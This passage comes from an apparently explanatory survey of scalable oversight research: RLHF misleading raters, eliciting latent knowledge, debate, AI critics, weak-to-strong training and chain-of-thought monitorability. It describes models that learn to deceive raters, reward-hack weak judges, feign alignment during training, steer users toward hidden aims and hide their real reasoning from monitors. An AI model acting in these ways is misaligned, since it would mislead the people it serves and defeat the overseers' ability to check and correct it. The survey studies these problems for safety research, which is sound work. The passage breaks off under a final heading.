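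Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues defended the missing text as a realistic feature of human evaluation, since busy people don't read long sources either. The defence has some merit, but it changes what the experiment tests. A reward model without the passage is like a rater who can't follow the work at all, so the experiment shows what can happen when the gap is that wide. The rerun suggests that training can improve accuracy when the gap is small. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

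A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), compared a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80 per cent of its responses got the highest satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48 per cent increase. In an online marketplace test, all four kinds of misleading language measured became more common. On political questions, weasel words rose by 9.8 per cent and literally true but misleading statements by 4.1 per cent. Unlike the earlier experiment, this one measured misleading language directly. It shows that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together, but not how many people the language misled.

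Raters who can't judge an answer when they read it may judge it better after seeing its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) tests this by simulating those consequences before collecting the rating. It reports that models trained this way outperformed ordinary RLHF models on every measure, including outside the setting they were trained in. The bakery owner would rate her tax plan much more accurately after an audit, but a simulated audit helps only if whoever writes the simulation knows what a real auditor would find.

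Raters' opinions may also be less settled than the method assumes. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had people compare unfamiliar texts and secretly swapped some of their stated preferences. They missed 91 per cent of the swaps. Wu also trained reward models on partly corrupted labels. The reward signal fell by half once between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, but the usual accuracy measure hardly changed. A developer who tracked only that measure could miss a serious problem with the ratings.

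### Asking the model what it knows

A model that makes subtle errors may have information that would expose them, so one could try to close the gap by asking the model for it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, explains why it is hard to train a model to share this information. It describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show if it carries out a given plan, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow.

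Some plans would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake. The video would look fine, but to predict it correctly, the system would have to work out that it would show a fake. So the system seems to have the information that people need. The developers train part of it, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer.

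Two quite different reporters would do equally well in that training. A direct translator expresses in human terms what the system has worked out. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | Used in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | yes | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A thief takes it in full view | yes | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
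| A thief leaves a perfect fake | no | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

The reporters differ only in the last row, where people need the answer most. They have the same training loss, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

Mistakes by the people who label the training cases make matters worse. Suppose they predictably mislabel 20 cases in 1,000. The translator's answers differ from their labels on those 20, so it scores 980. The simulator reproduces the mistakes and scores 1,000, so training would favor it.

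Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to collect better training data. In one, a person runs the vault, tries to fool another person, and then labels the result herself, since she knows what she did. This catches a reporter that answers as an ordinary viewer of the video would. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough viewer, one who checks for every trick a person might think of, could pass this test and still miss a trick that relied on physics unknown to humans. With AI help, people can label a wider range of cases, but the system may still learn facts faster than anyone can explain them.

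Developers could also look for signs that a reporter contains a model of human beliefs, for instance by testing how easily they can adapt it to predict other things about people. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews proposals submitted to a competition, objects that a human simulator could be scrambled to make it hard to adapt to other uses. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, even the scrambled version might be simpler than an honest reporter, so training might produce it instead.

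*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable. It proves two results about a model that does as well as possible on its training feedback. If the people or programs giving the feedback make mistakes that the model can learn to predict, the model will end up giving the answers they would approve. If they make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the model may still end up giving the answers they would approve.

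One example is a model that labels code as correct or incorrect. Engineers label the training examples, and every label is right. The model might have learned to recognise correct code, or to predict what an engineer would say. Both give the same labels except on code with a bug too subtle for engineers to find.

The word "impossibility" in the title overstates the result. The second theorem shows that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee an honest model if training doesn't favour any model over others that perform equally well. It doesn't show how likely a dishonest model is. Real training does favour some models, because some solutions are easier to reach. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that translating would be the natural way to answer, since the system already has an understanding of the scene. Proving whether it is would require knowing much more about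 which solutions are easy to reach in training.

Developers could also look inside the model instead of relying on its answers. Wen and colleagues tried a method that reads a model's internal activity. The method had detected deliberately planted faults almost perfectly, but on their own models it did little better than guessing. The failure is hard to interpret, because a model may contain no information that its answer is wrong, in which case no method could extract it.

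A pure imitator is trained to act as a human simulator. The bakery owner may miss out on something the model has learned that tax lawyers don't know, but the model's advice is no worse than a lawyer's. A system that searches for plans people will approve is more dangerous, because it can find plans with faults people can't see, and a reporter that simulates people will say those plans are sound.

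### Whether a very capable imitator would be safe

People's worst fear about a system they can't follow is that it will take control from them. Cohen and Hutter argue that imitation makes this very unlikely, however capable the imitator is. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A system that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human. Training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from people, so better training makes such behaviour less likely.

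No real imitator is perfect, but random departures from human behaviour don't weaken the argument much. If each decision has a one in a million chance of being something no human would do, a system that makes a billion decisions a day will make about a thousand such errors daily. A takeover would need a long series of errors that all served one plan, and unrelated errors won't do that. The critics therefore need to explain why something inside the imitator would coordinate its errors.

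Yudkowsky suggests that predicting people well may require a part of the system to decide what to think about. That part would have the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, so it might try to seize control of the world to get them.

Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part could plan only with some picture of what its choices do. In the simplest picture, a choice affects the calculation under way, and nothing after the prediction comes out matters. This picture has always been accurate enough in training. Considering a takeover would require a more complicated picture in which the part's choices also affect the outside world, and training has never included an example of that. The part may contain a lot of information about the world, including how computers affect it, because it needs that to predict people. But it doesn't need to represent its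 own choices as having such effects. Gaining power over the following year would also be an odd strategy for predicting the next word.

That reply seems right for a system that learns from a fixed record of what people did. The reply depends on the system preferring simple explanations, which is plausible, though nobody has shown it for such large networks.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, raises a different worry. An imitator might learn to "achieve this goal as well as possible", because that can be a simpler rule than "achieve it as a person would", and then apply it ruthlessly. Cohen and Hutter answer that even the most diligent human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of the result, so the training data would quickly rule out the simpler rule. Krueger has also suggested that a network might learn to plan before it learns how limited human planning is. This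 danger would be temporary and would matter mainly if somebody used the system partway through training.

The most discussed objection is deceptive alignment, in which a system with a goal of its own imitates people during training only because it expects that training would otherwise change it. Once in use, it would pursue that goal. During training, it would be hard to tell from an honest imitator. The idea comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who said only that this might happen.

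Cohen and Hutter first object that the system would need to know that it persists from one training step to the next and will later be deployed. Neither belief helps it predict what a person would write.

They also argue that training would gradually remove the hidden planner. Some part of the system has to compute what a human would do, and during training the planner only approves the result. A part that always approved would work just as well, so training would put the planner's share of the network to better use. The planner couldn't prevent this, because doing anything other than approving would make the predictions worse.

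The planner and the imitation might share the same part of the network, so that training couldn't change one without changing the other. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to recognise both pictures and music. If developers keep training it only on pictures, it gradually loses its ability to recognise music. They expect the same to happen to an unused planner, but concede that this depends on the network's design and isn't "a knockdown argument".

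On balance, they have the stronger case. Each critic describes something that could happen inside an imitator, but none gives a good reason to expect it. Still, refuting six arguments doesn't rule out others, and neither side has experiments on systems capable enough to test the question. The conclusion also covers only threats to the whole species. Many people have done terrible things that fall short of that, and a good imitator could copy them if prompted to.

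### Imitation that produces optimisation, and the reverse

Christiano makes this dispute easier to test by distinguishing systems in which imitation produces optimisation from those in which the reverse happens. An optimiser, in his sense, searches for whatever best achieves a goal. An imitator of chess players, for example, may look ahead because strong players do. In the reverse case, a system with a powerful general ability to plan might use it to work out what a person would do. Christiano expects most real systems to be messier than either description, but he thinks the difference is central.

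If imitation comes first, the planning should resemble human planning, with human limits and steps an expert could follow. If optimisation comes first, only the output has to look human. The steps behind it could be as alien as a chess engine's, and the hidden planner that Cohen and Hutter consider unlikely would then have a way to develop.

Christiano judged that existing language models were clearly of the first kind. It was much easier to get them to solve a hard problem by having them imitate a person solving one than by giving them a prediction task that required the solution. In the list of primes example, a model is much more likely to find the factors if it writes out trial divisions, as a student would, than if it has to predict them immediately after the equals sign.

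Christiano treats each more capable model that shows this pattern as weak evidence that any change to the second kind will come later than one might have feared. Others reply that a big enough change in ability could reverse the pattern. They argue that a full model of a human brain is very complicated, and that a general reasoner that could work out how people behave might be a simpler way to predict them. His observation also applies less to today's leading models, because reinforcement learning has since trained many of them to solve problems directly.

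### What changes once developers add rewards

Cohen and Hutter explicitly limit their argument to imitation, which they think poses a small risk. They see more risk in reinforcement learning systems that plan over the long term, and they think governments will have to restrict those systems.

Each step of their case relies on the imitation objective. A takeover is a bad imitation of a person, but it might still earn a reward. A model rewarded for finishing a long task on a computer observes its choices changing files and websites before the reward arrives, so learning a model of the world that includes its own effects would help it earn the reward. Planning would also raise its reward, so training would preserve a planner rather than gradually remove it. The examples in Hubinger and colleagues' paper were already of reinforcement learning.

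The leading language models fall between the two cases. During reinforcement learning, developers often penalise a model for straying from the imitator it started as. With enough training, this gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the imitator would propose a certain tax scheme once in a million times, and raters give that scheme a reward of 1 and everything else 0. If β is 0.1, the trained model proposes the scheme about 2 per cent of the time. If β is 0.05, it does so 99.8 per cent of the time. A modest change in one setting can therefore turn something that almost no lawyer would suggest into the model's usual advice, provided that training comes across it at all.

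How much the gap matters depends on what the training rewards. Rewarding single answers does little to encourage long-term planning, but it can teach a model to produce tax schemes whose faults the raters don't notice. Rewarding the outcome of month-long projects does more to encourage planning ahead and acquiring resources, and people will find the model's intermediate steps harder to judge. Cohen and Hutter don't say how much reward training an imitator can undergo before their safety argument no longer holds.

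## Judging difficult work with AI assistance

When no proof checker or test suite applies, an overseer who can't follow a model's work may still be able to judge it with help from another AI system. Scalable oversight is researchers' term for methods of supervising systems that outperform their overseers. These methods are hard to test, because someone has to know the right answers while the people using the method don't.

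### A test with non-experts and experts

Ajeya Cotra proposed a suitable test in 2021, which she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then use the model to do the task, or train it to do the task better, without help from experts or from anything experts have written. Once the non-experts think they have succeeded, the experts score the result.

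In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on both good research and a great deal of nonsense, and doctors then judge the advice. The non-experts face the same problem everyone would face with a model that had surpassed the best doctors, except that doctors can tell them afterwards whether the advice was sound.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested a simple form of AI assistance. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that was often wrong. Some answered specialised exam questions, while others had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story, which was too long to read in that time.

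| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants and the model did better together than either did alone, because the participants learned when to believe the model. They came to trust its facts but not its arithmetic. They asked it about each answer option separately, clearing the conversation in between, so they could spot contradictions. For questions about stories, they asked the model for a quotation and looked for it in the text.

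However, their confidence grew more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, help from the model raised average confidence from 54 to 80 per cent and accuracy from 57 to 75 per cent. Even the group's most confident answers were wrong 19 per cent of the time. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because they knew too little about the subject to doubt it.

The experiment was also easier than the full test. It used an answer key instead of experts, and participants saw the right answer after each question, which people supervising a superhuman model couldn't expect. The researchers left out one participant from each group who had beaten the model unaided. The people working alone couldn't search the web, so the model may have helped the others partly by giving them something to consult. But a search engine might not have helped much with hard questions, since non-experts did badly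 on GPQA even with web access.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to people who describe in ordinary language the software they want. It notes that reviewing the finished code takes expertise, and that coding errors are easy to confuse with misunderstandings about what the person wanted.

The design works only where trustworthy experts exist. Leike prefers a test that doesn't require anyone who could do the whole task. Researchers take a real answer, plant a flaw in it, and show people either the original or the flawed version, with or without AI help. Because the researchers know where the flaw is, they can count how often people find it. But planted flaws may differ from natural ones, and an AI assistant might detect signs of tampering without understanding the flaw.

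### AI critics

An AI critic reads a question and an answer and lists problems, each attached to a particular passage. The overseer then only has to check those problems.

Planted flaws are useful for training critics as well as testing them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT. Programmers inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to score well on it. Raters normally reward whatever seems right to them, but these raters knew about at least one real bug because they had inserted it.

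In one example, ChatGPT had to write a program that opened files only from a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's location started with "/safedir". The critic pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass.

CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, caught many more planted bugs than paid reviewers, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. McAleese and colleagues think some programmers could surely have beaten the model.

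The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, and its longer critiques reported more real bugs and more imaginary ones. Reviewers who edited the critic's list caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports. But those reviewers were programmers, and if a critic raises twelve objections to the bakery owner's tax plan and three are sound, she may not be able to tell which. If it raises none, she has nothing to check, and the plan may still be bad.

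*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that people who had a model's critiques noticed more flaws in about the same time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites the earlier paper's finding that larger models write better critiques but also answers that are harder to criticise. Better critics may therefore only keep pace with the models they criticise.

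*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from weaker models improved the work of stronger ones, though poor critiques helped less. It paired a model that solved 40 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems at the first attempt with one that solved 72 per cent.

AI assistance can also protect people from manipulation. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions with an AI adviser that sometimes had a hidden aim, such as steering them into an investment fund with high fees. The adviser achieved that aim 65.4 per cent of the time, but only 30.4 per cent when a weaker model followed the conversation and privately warned the participant. The warnings also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to accept good advice from honest advisers.

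How an assistant presents its findings also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI system checked whether 1,918 sentences were accurate. The system was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of people 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the system 60.5 per cent. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent when those sentences were left to people, and to 91.3 per cent when the people were also shown the evidence the system had found, without its verdict.

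When the system showed its verdict and confidence along with the evidence, people relied on it too much. The best kind of help also changed with experience. Once people had practised, even the evidence stopped improving their accuracy.

A critic's objection may itself be too hard to check. For example, proving that a large program has a bug might take a complicated test, which could contain bugs of its own. Leike suggests building up assistance in levels. Developers first train an assistant on tasks that people can judge unaided. People then use it to judge harder tasks, developers train a second assistant on those, and so on. He considers it an open problem to tell which level a task belongs to, and therefore whether people can trust the assistant with it. An assistant that recognised when people could not check its work could misbehave on those tasks without being caught.

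### How a debate works

Rewarding a critic model for finding fault does not train it to defend a good answer. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge reads the arguments and picks a winner. Developers can use the verdict as a reward, so that training reinforces whatever wins debates. The method relies on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

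*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) includes a question that shows how this could help a judge who doesn't know the answer. The question is whether United States policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic air travel or focused on exploratory research. The first answer is right. Suppose the judge has never heard of a supersonic airliner.

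The debater with the right answer might start by saying that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 and that American rules kept it from flying faster than sound over land. Its opponent might say that Congress cut off funding for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, before one had flown. Both statements are true, and the judge can't yet tell which matters more.

The first debater then points out that Concorde was British and French, so the cancellation of the American project doesn't show that Concorde never flew. The opponent now has to explain Concorde's flights, perhaps by claiming that they were only tests. That narrows the dispute to whether airlines sold tickets. An old timetable would settle it, and the judge can read one even though she couldn't have answered the original question.

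This works only if the honest debater can find the weak point in a false argument. Suppose an argument has 200 steps, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong. The whole argument has only a 13 per cent chance of being sound, but any step the honest debater challenges is probably correct. The debater may correctly reject the conclusion without being able to show the judge where the argument fails. Researchers call such arguments obfuscated and have designed more elaborate forms of debate to deal with them.

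### Experiments with judges

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for several versions of a debate experiment on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short arguments.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single copy of the model argued for one answer and the judges could question it, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Combining several judges' verdicts after a debate, giving more weight to confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

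This is the strongest evidence so far that debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs, but the judges started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. About 90 people judged the basic debates, so the final 57.6 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. That isn't clearly better than guessing or than the result with a single adviser. The judges also relied on the debaters for facts, whereas a real overseer could look up the timetable.

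Debate may also mislead people less often than a single persuasive adviser does. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debate sessions, compared with 22.9 per cent of sessions with a single adviser.

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like to use weaker AI models instead, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this could be due to chance. When several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, copies in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Panels of different models didn't show this pattern.

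Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed results. They tested five pairs of models on programming and visual puzzles. In each pair, the weaker model judged a solution that one copy of the stronger model had proposed and another had criticised. In three pairs, debate helped the judge tell right solutions from wrong ones, mainly by making it 7 to 10 points less likely to approve a wrong one. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's claims without checking them.

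Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. Elasky and colleagues also cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared debate with three other kinds of oversight. Debate did best at a given difference in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system got stronger.

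### Training models through debate

Debate can help a judge assess a single answer but still fail in training, where a model has many chances to discover what the judge gets wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tested debate in training at Google DeepMind, using mathematics problems and a weaker model as the judge. One copy of the stronger model wrote a solution and another criticised it. The judge then voted eight times on whether the solution was right. The first copy's reward was the share of votes for the solution, and the critic's was the share against. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

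Without a critic, the author learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, its accuracy held up for much longer. This matters more than peak accuracy, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

At its best, the model reached an accuracy of 72.6 per cent without a critic, 74.7 with one, and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded it for answers that really were right. Debate therefore recovered

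(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45 per cent

of what the developers lost by relying on the weak judge. That sounds like a lot, but it amounts to about 2 percentage points.

The result also depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because their length impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that unless developers restrict the debaters, debate training probably leads them to fool the judge. But a critic with only 150 words can't explain a complicated error very clearly.

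### When a model's advantage is what it knows

The original theory of debate assumes that a model's advantage over its judge is computing power. For example, a judge may be unable to check whether White can force a win from some chess position because there are far too many continuations to examine. Two debaters who play perfectly can settle the question by playing out a single continuation. If White can force a win, the debater arguing for White will win however the other replies, so the judge only has to look at the final position.

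Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, doubt that this will be future models' advantage. The hardest problems of this kind are probably beyond any computer that could exist. When an AI system seems to solve one, as AlphaFold does when it predicts protein shapes, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. On this view, the model's advantage comes from learning facts about the world that people haven't.

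The chess judge can work out what the final position means because she knows the rules. But suppose a model has learned from millions of medical records that a certain pattern in blood tests predicts kidney failure. The judge can't confirm that by reasoning from what she already knows, so the debaters would have to produce evidence she can assess. The theory also has to explain how the debaters learn what is true when the judge gives them only a verdict.

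Lechner and colleagues model this as a series of yes-or-no questions. For each question, a proposer suggests an answer, then takes turns with a responder making arguments from a finite list. Both debaters then hear the judge's verdict but never learn the true answer. The model assumes that the judge reaches the right answer whenever both sides argue as well as possible. The debaters don't know exactly how the judge responds to arguments, but they know a set of possible judges that includes the real one.

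The main result is about debaters who cooperate to find the truth and follow a fixed strategy. The lowest limit they can guarantee on their number of wrong answers equals the debate learning dimension, which depends on the set of possible judges and the length of the debate. Roughly, this dimension is large if judges who disagree about the answers can give the same verdicts for a long time. If it is infinite, the debaters can't guarantee that they will ever stop making mistakes.

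Debaters who only try to win can do much worse. A responder facing a perfect proposer loses every debate whatever it says. If it prepares only for that worst case, agreeing with everything is as good a strategy as any, and a proposer's initial wrong answer may never be corrected. Lechner and colleagues therefore suggest penalising the responder only for losing debates it could have won. They also construct a case where, even with this change, opposing debaters can be wrong half the time while cooperating ones make at most one mistake.

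These examples are artificial, and cooperation isn't an obvious remedy. If nobody knows the right answer, developers can't reward two debaters for finding it together. Debaters that cooperated in good faith would also already be honest, which is what oversight is supposed to ensure.

The result about mistaken verdicts is more worrying. When a model learns from correct answers with a few errors mixed in, its own error rate can approach the share of errors. In debate, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to

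(wrong verdicts) × (debate learning dimension)

Suppose the dimension is 20 and the judge is wrong on 100 of 10,000 questions. If the constant of proportionality were 1, the debaters would get 2,000 answers wrong, so an error rate of 1 per cent in judging would become 20 per cent in the answers. Carro and colleagues' judges were wrong after 42 per cent of the basic debates.

### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

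Another approach relies on what the stronger model has already learned. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested it in 2023 under the name weak-to-strong generalisation, using a weak model in place of human overseers. They trained the weak model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a strong model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The strong model was usually more accurate than the weak one. When a model at the level of GPT-2 provided the labels for GPT-4, the best version of the method brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

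This can happen because the strong model has already learned a great deal from pre-training. If the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern, the simplest rule that fits most of the labels may be the correct one, and the strong model may learn that rule without learning the mistakes. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats the effect as drawing out knowledge the strong model already has, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines what pre-training contributes.

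To measure the effect, researchers compare the student with its teacher and with a strong model trained on correct answers:

share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 80 per cent of the time, the student 88 per cent, and the strong model trained on correct answers 96 per cent. The student has then recovered 8 of the 16 points between the teacher and the strong model, or half the gap. It is still wrong on 12 per cent of questions, and the measure doesn't show which ones. No one could calculate the measure for a task beyond human experts, because they would need correct answers to train the comparison model and to score all three.

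The method also fails when the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern, because the student can then learn to give the teacher's answers, mistakes included, like the human simulator in the diamond-and-vault example. Human overseers' mistakes often follow patterns, and more capable students learn them better.

The experiments may also overstate how well the method works. The strong models were trained on a great deal of human text about the tasks, so the labels may only have elicited answers that people had already written down. If a model discovered something no person has described, that knowledge might be harder to elicit. Kenton and colleagues' result is also a warning, because their model was stronger than its judge and still learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Training on a fixed set of labels gives a model less opportunity to do this than training that rewards its own attempts.

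### Training for readable work

Developers can also train the stronger model to produce work that a weaker overseer can check. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics with a prover–verifier game. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, estimates whether each one is right. Training rewards the prover in some rounds for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in others for wrong solutions that it scores highly. The verifier then trains on both kinds, and the game repeats.

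The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became easier for people to check in a limited time. But the deceptive solutions became harder for people to see through, so the method also produces a model that is good at deceiving people, which developers have to keep out of use. Elasky and colleagues note that such games train for readable reasoning rather than true conclusions. Kirchner and colleagues could train for both only because they knew the answers to the problems.

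The readable prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer. A less accurate model can still be safer to use if its mistakes are easier to catch. Suppose one model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and a checker catches a fifth of its mistakes, while a more readable model answers 900 correctly and the checker catches four-fifths. The checker misses 40 wrong answers from the first model and 20 from the second.

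That advantage disappears when nobody checks the reasoning. For example, a company whose customers never read the reasoning behind its tax advice has little commercial reason to give up 50 right answers for clearer explanations.

### Whether written reasoning stays readable

Leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives overseers something to check even if they can't understand the final answer. This reasoning starts out readable because the models learned it from people's worked solutions, proofs and arguments in the training text.

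Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does not reward a model for keeping its reasoning readable. A clear derivation and a page of private shorthand that reach the same answer earn the same reward, and if the shorthand leads to the right answer slightly more often, training will favour it. A length penalty also favours shorthand, since dropping words that help only a human reader does the least harm to the answer. Penalising the model for departing from the imitator it started as will slow the change, but a long enough run of rewards can outweigh that penalty.

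In September 2026, OpenAI said the reasoning of its leading model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning it was harder to detect problems by reading it.

Developers could reward readable reasoning directly, but a person or a program would then have to score how the reasoning looks. A model might learn to write reasoning that looks harmless while leaving out the reasoning that determines its answer, just as it can learn from ratings to disguise errors in its answers.

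Even reasoning that reads well may not help an overseer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether people can see a model's reasoning, whether that reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer, and whether a monitor can use it to detect a problem. A model's reasoning can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

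In one experiment, three AI judges assessed other models' analyses of possible security flaws in code. The judges saw the code, the reasoning, the conclusion and a reference answer. Their combined verdict was right on 42 per cent of one model's analyses, whereas calling every analysis correct would have been right on 53 per cent. Across the analyses from three models, the judges recognised only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones.

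In one case, all three judges accepted a model's false claim that a program would copy more text than it had room for, while two human experts rejected it. The reasoning was readable. It was that the program stopped measuring the text at a hidden end marker and so underestimated its length. But the copying instructions stop at the same marker, so the text would fit.

In another experiment, a monitor that read the model's reasoning correctly identified which answers had changed after the model received a hint from a supposed authority. A simple rule that used only the final answers did just as well, so the result doesn't show that reading the reasoning helped.

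Outsiders often can't read a model's original reasoning, because some companies show users only a summary. Li, Ma and colleagues point out that a summary can leave out the hesitations and corrections that would have given a reader reason to be careful. If a bakery owner sends such a summary to her tax lawyer, he will be checking a tidier argument than the one the model wrote.

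## Keeping people able to understand what they approve

A comprehension gap can widen even if the model stays the same. People may have more work to approve than they can read, or they may hand over so much work that they lose the skill to judge it. They can also learn, which narrows the gap.

### More work than people can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

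The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. More people were also contributing, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

| Share of changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
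| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | 19% | 84% |

Suppose the company handled 100 changes a month before the target and 310 afterwards. The number of changes people commented on would have risen from 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed would have risen from 11 to about 99.

Reviewers were no more careless with AI-written code than with other code. He et al. compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. After the target was in place, changes the company labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review, and they received about 9 per cent more comments.

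The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This decline doesn't rule out faults that nobody has noticed yet, or code that will be hard to maintain. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so other companies may see a smaller increase. But it measured success by the number of merged changes, which did not reveal that people were reading a smaller share of the code.

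Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for a similar trend in public code. They studied 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI, and compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. The typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code by the end. In early 2024, reviewers wrote 3.96 comments per thousand lines of the code they reviewed. By June 2026 they wrote 1.82 on changes with no trace of AI use and 1.44 on changes with such traces. (Many AI tools leave no trace, so the first group probably includes AI-written code too.)

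Longer changes explain most of the apparent halving of reviewers' attention, as measured by comments per line. For changes with no trace of AI, the published counts work out at about 1.45 comments per reviewed change in early 2024 and 1.10 in June 2026, a fall of about a quarter, while the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 600. Some of those lines are in automatically generated files, which reviewers have less reason to read. Still, at 200 lines an hour, a 600-line change takes three hours to read properly, and few reviewers can spare that several times a day.

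Among changes with no trace of AI, the share that anybody reviewed stayed just under 80 per cent. The share reviewed fell most for 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, from about half to a fifth. But in projects that were active throughout, it was still 44 per cent for those accounts.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI work may overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who writes that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". AI agents add to the load by stopping to ask for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people answer so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them.

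### Losing skill, or never gaining it

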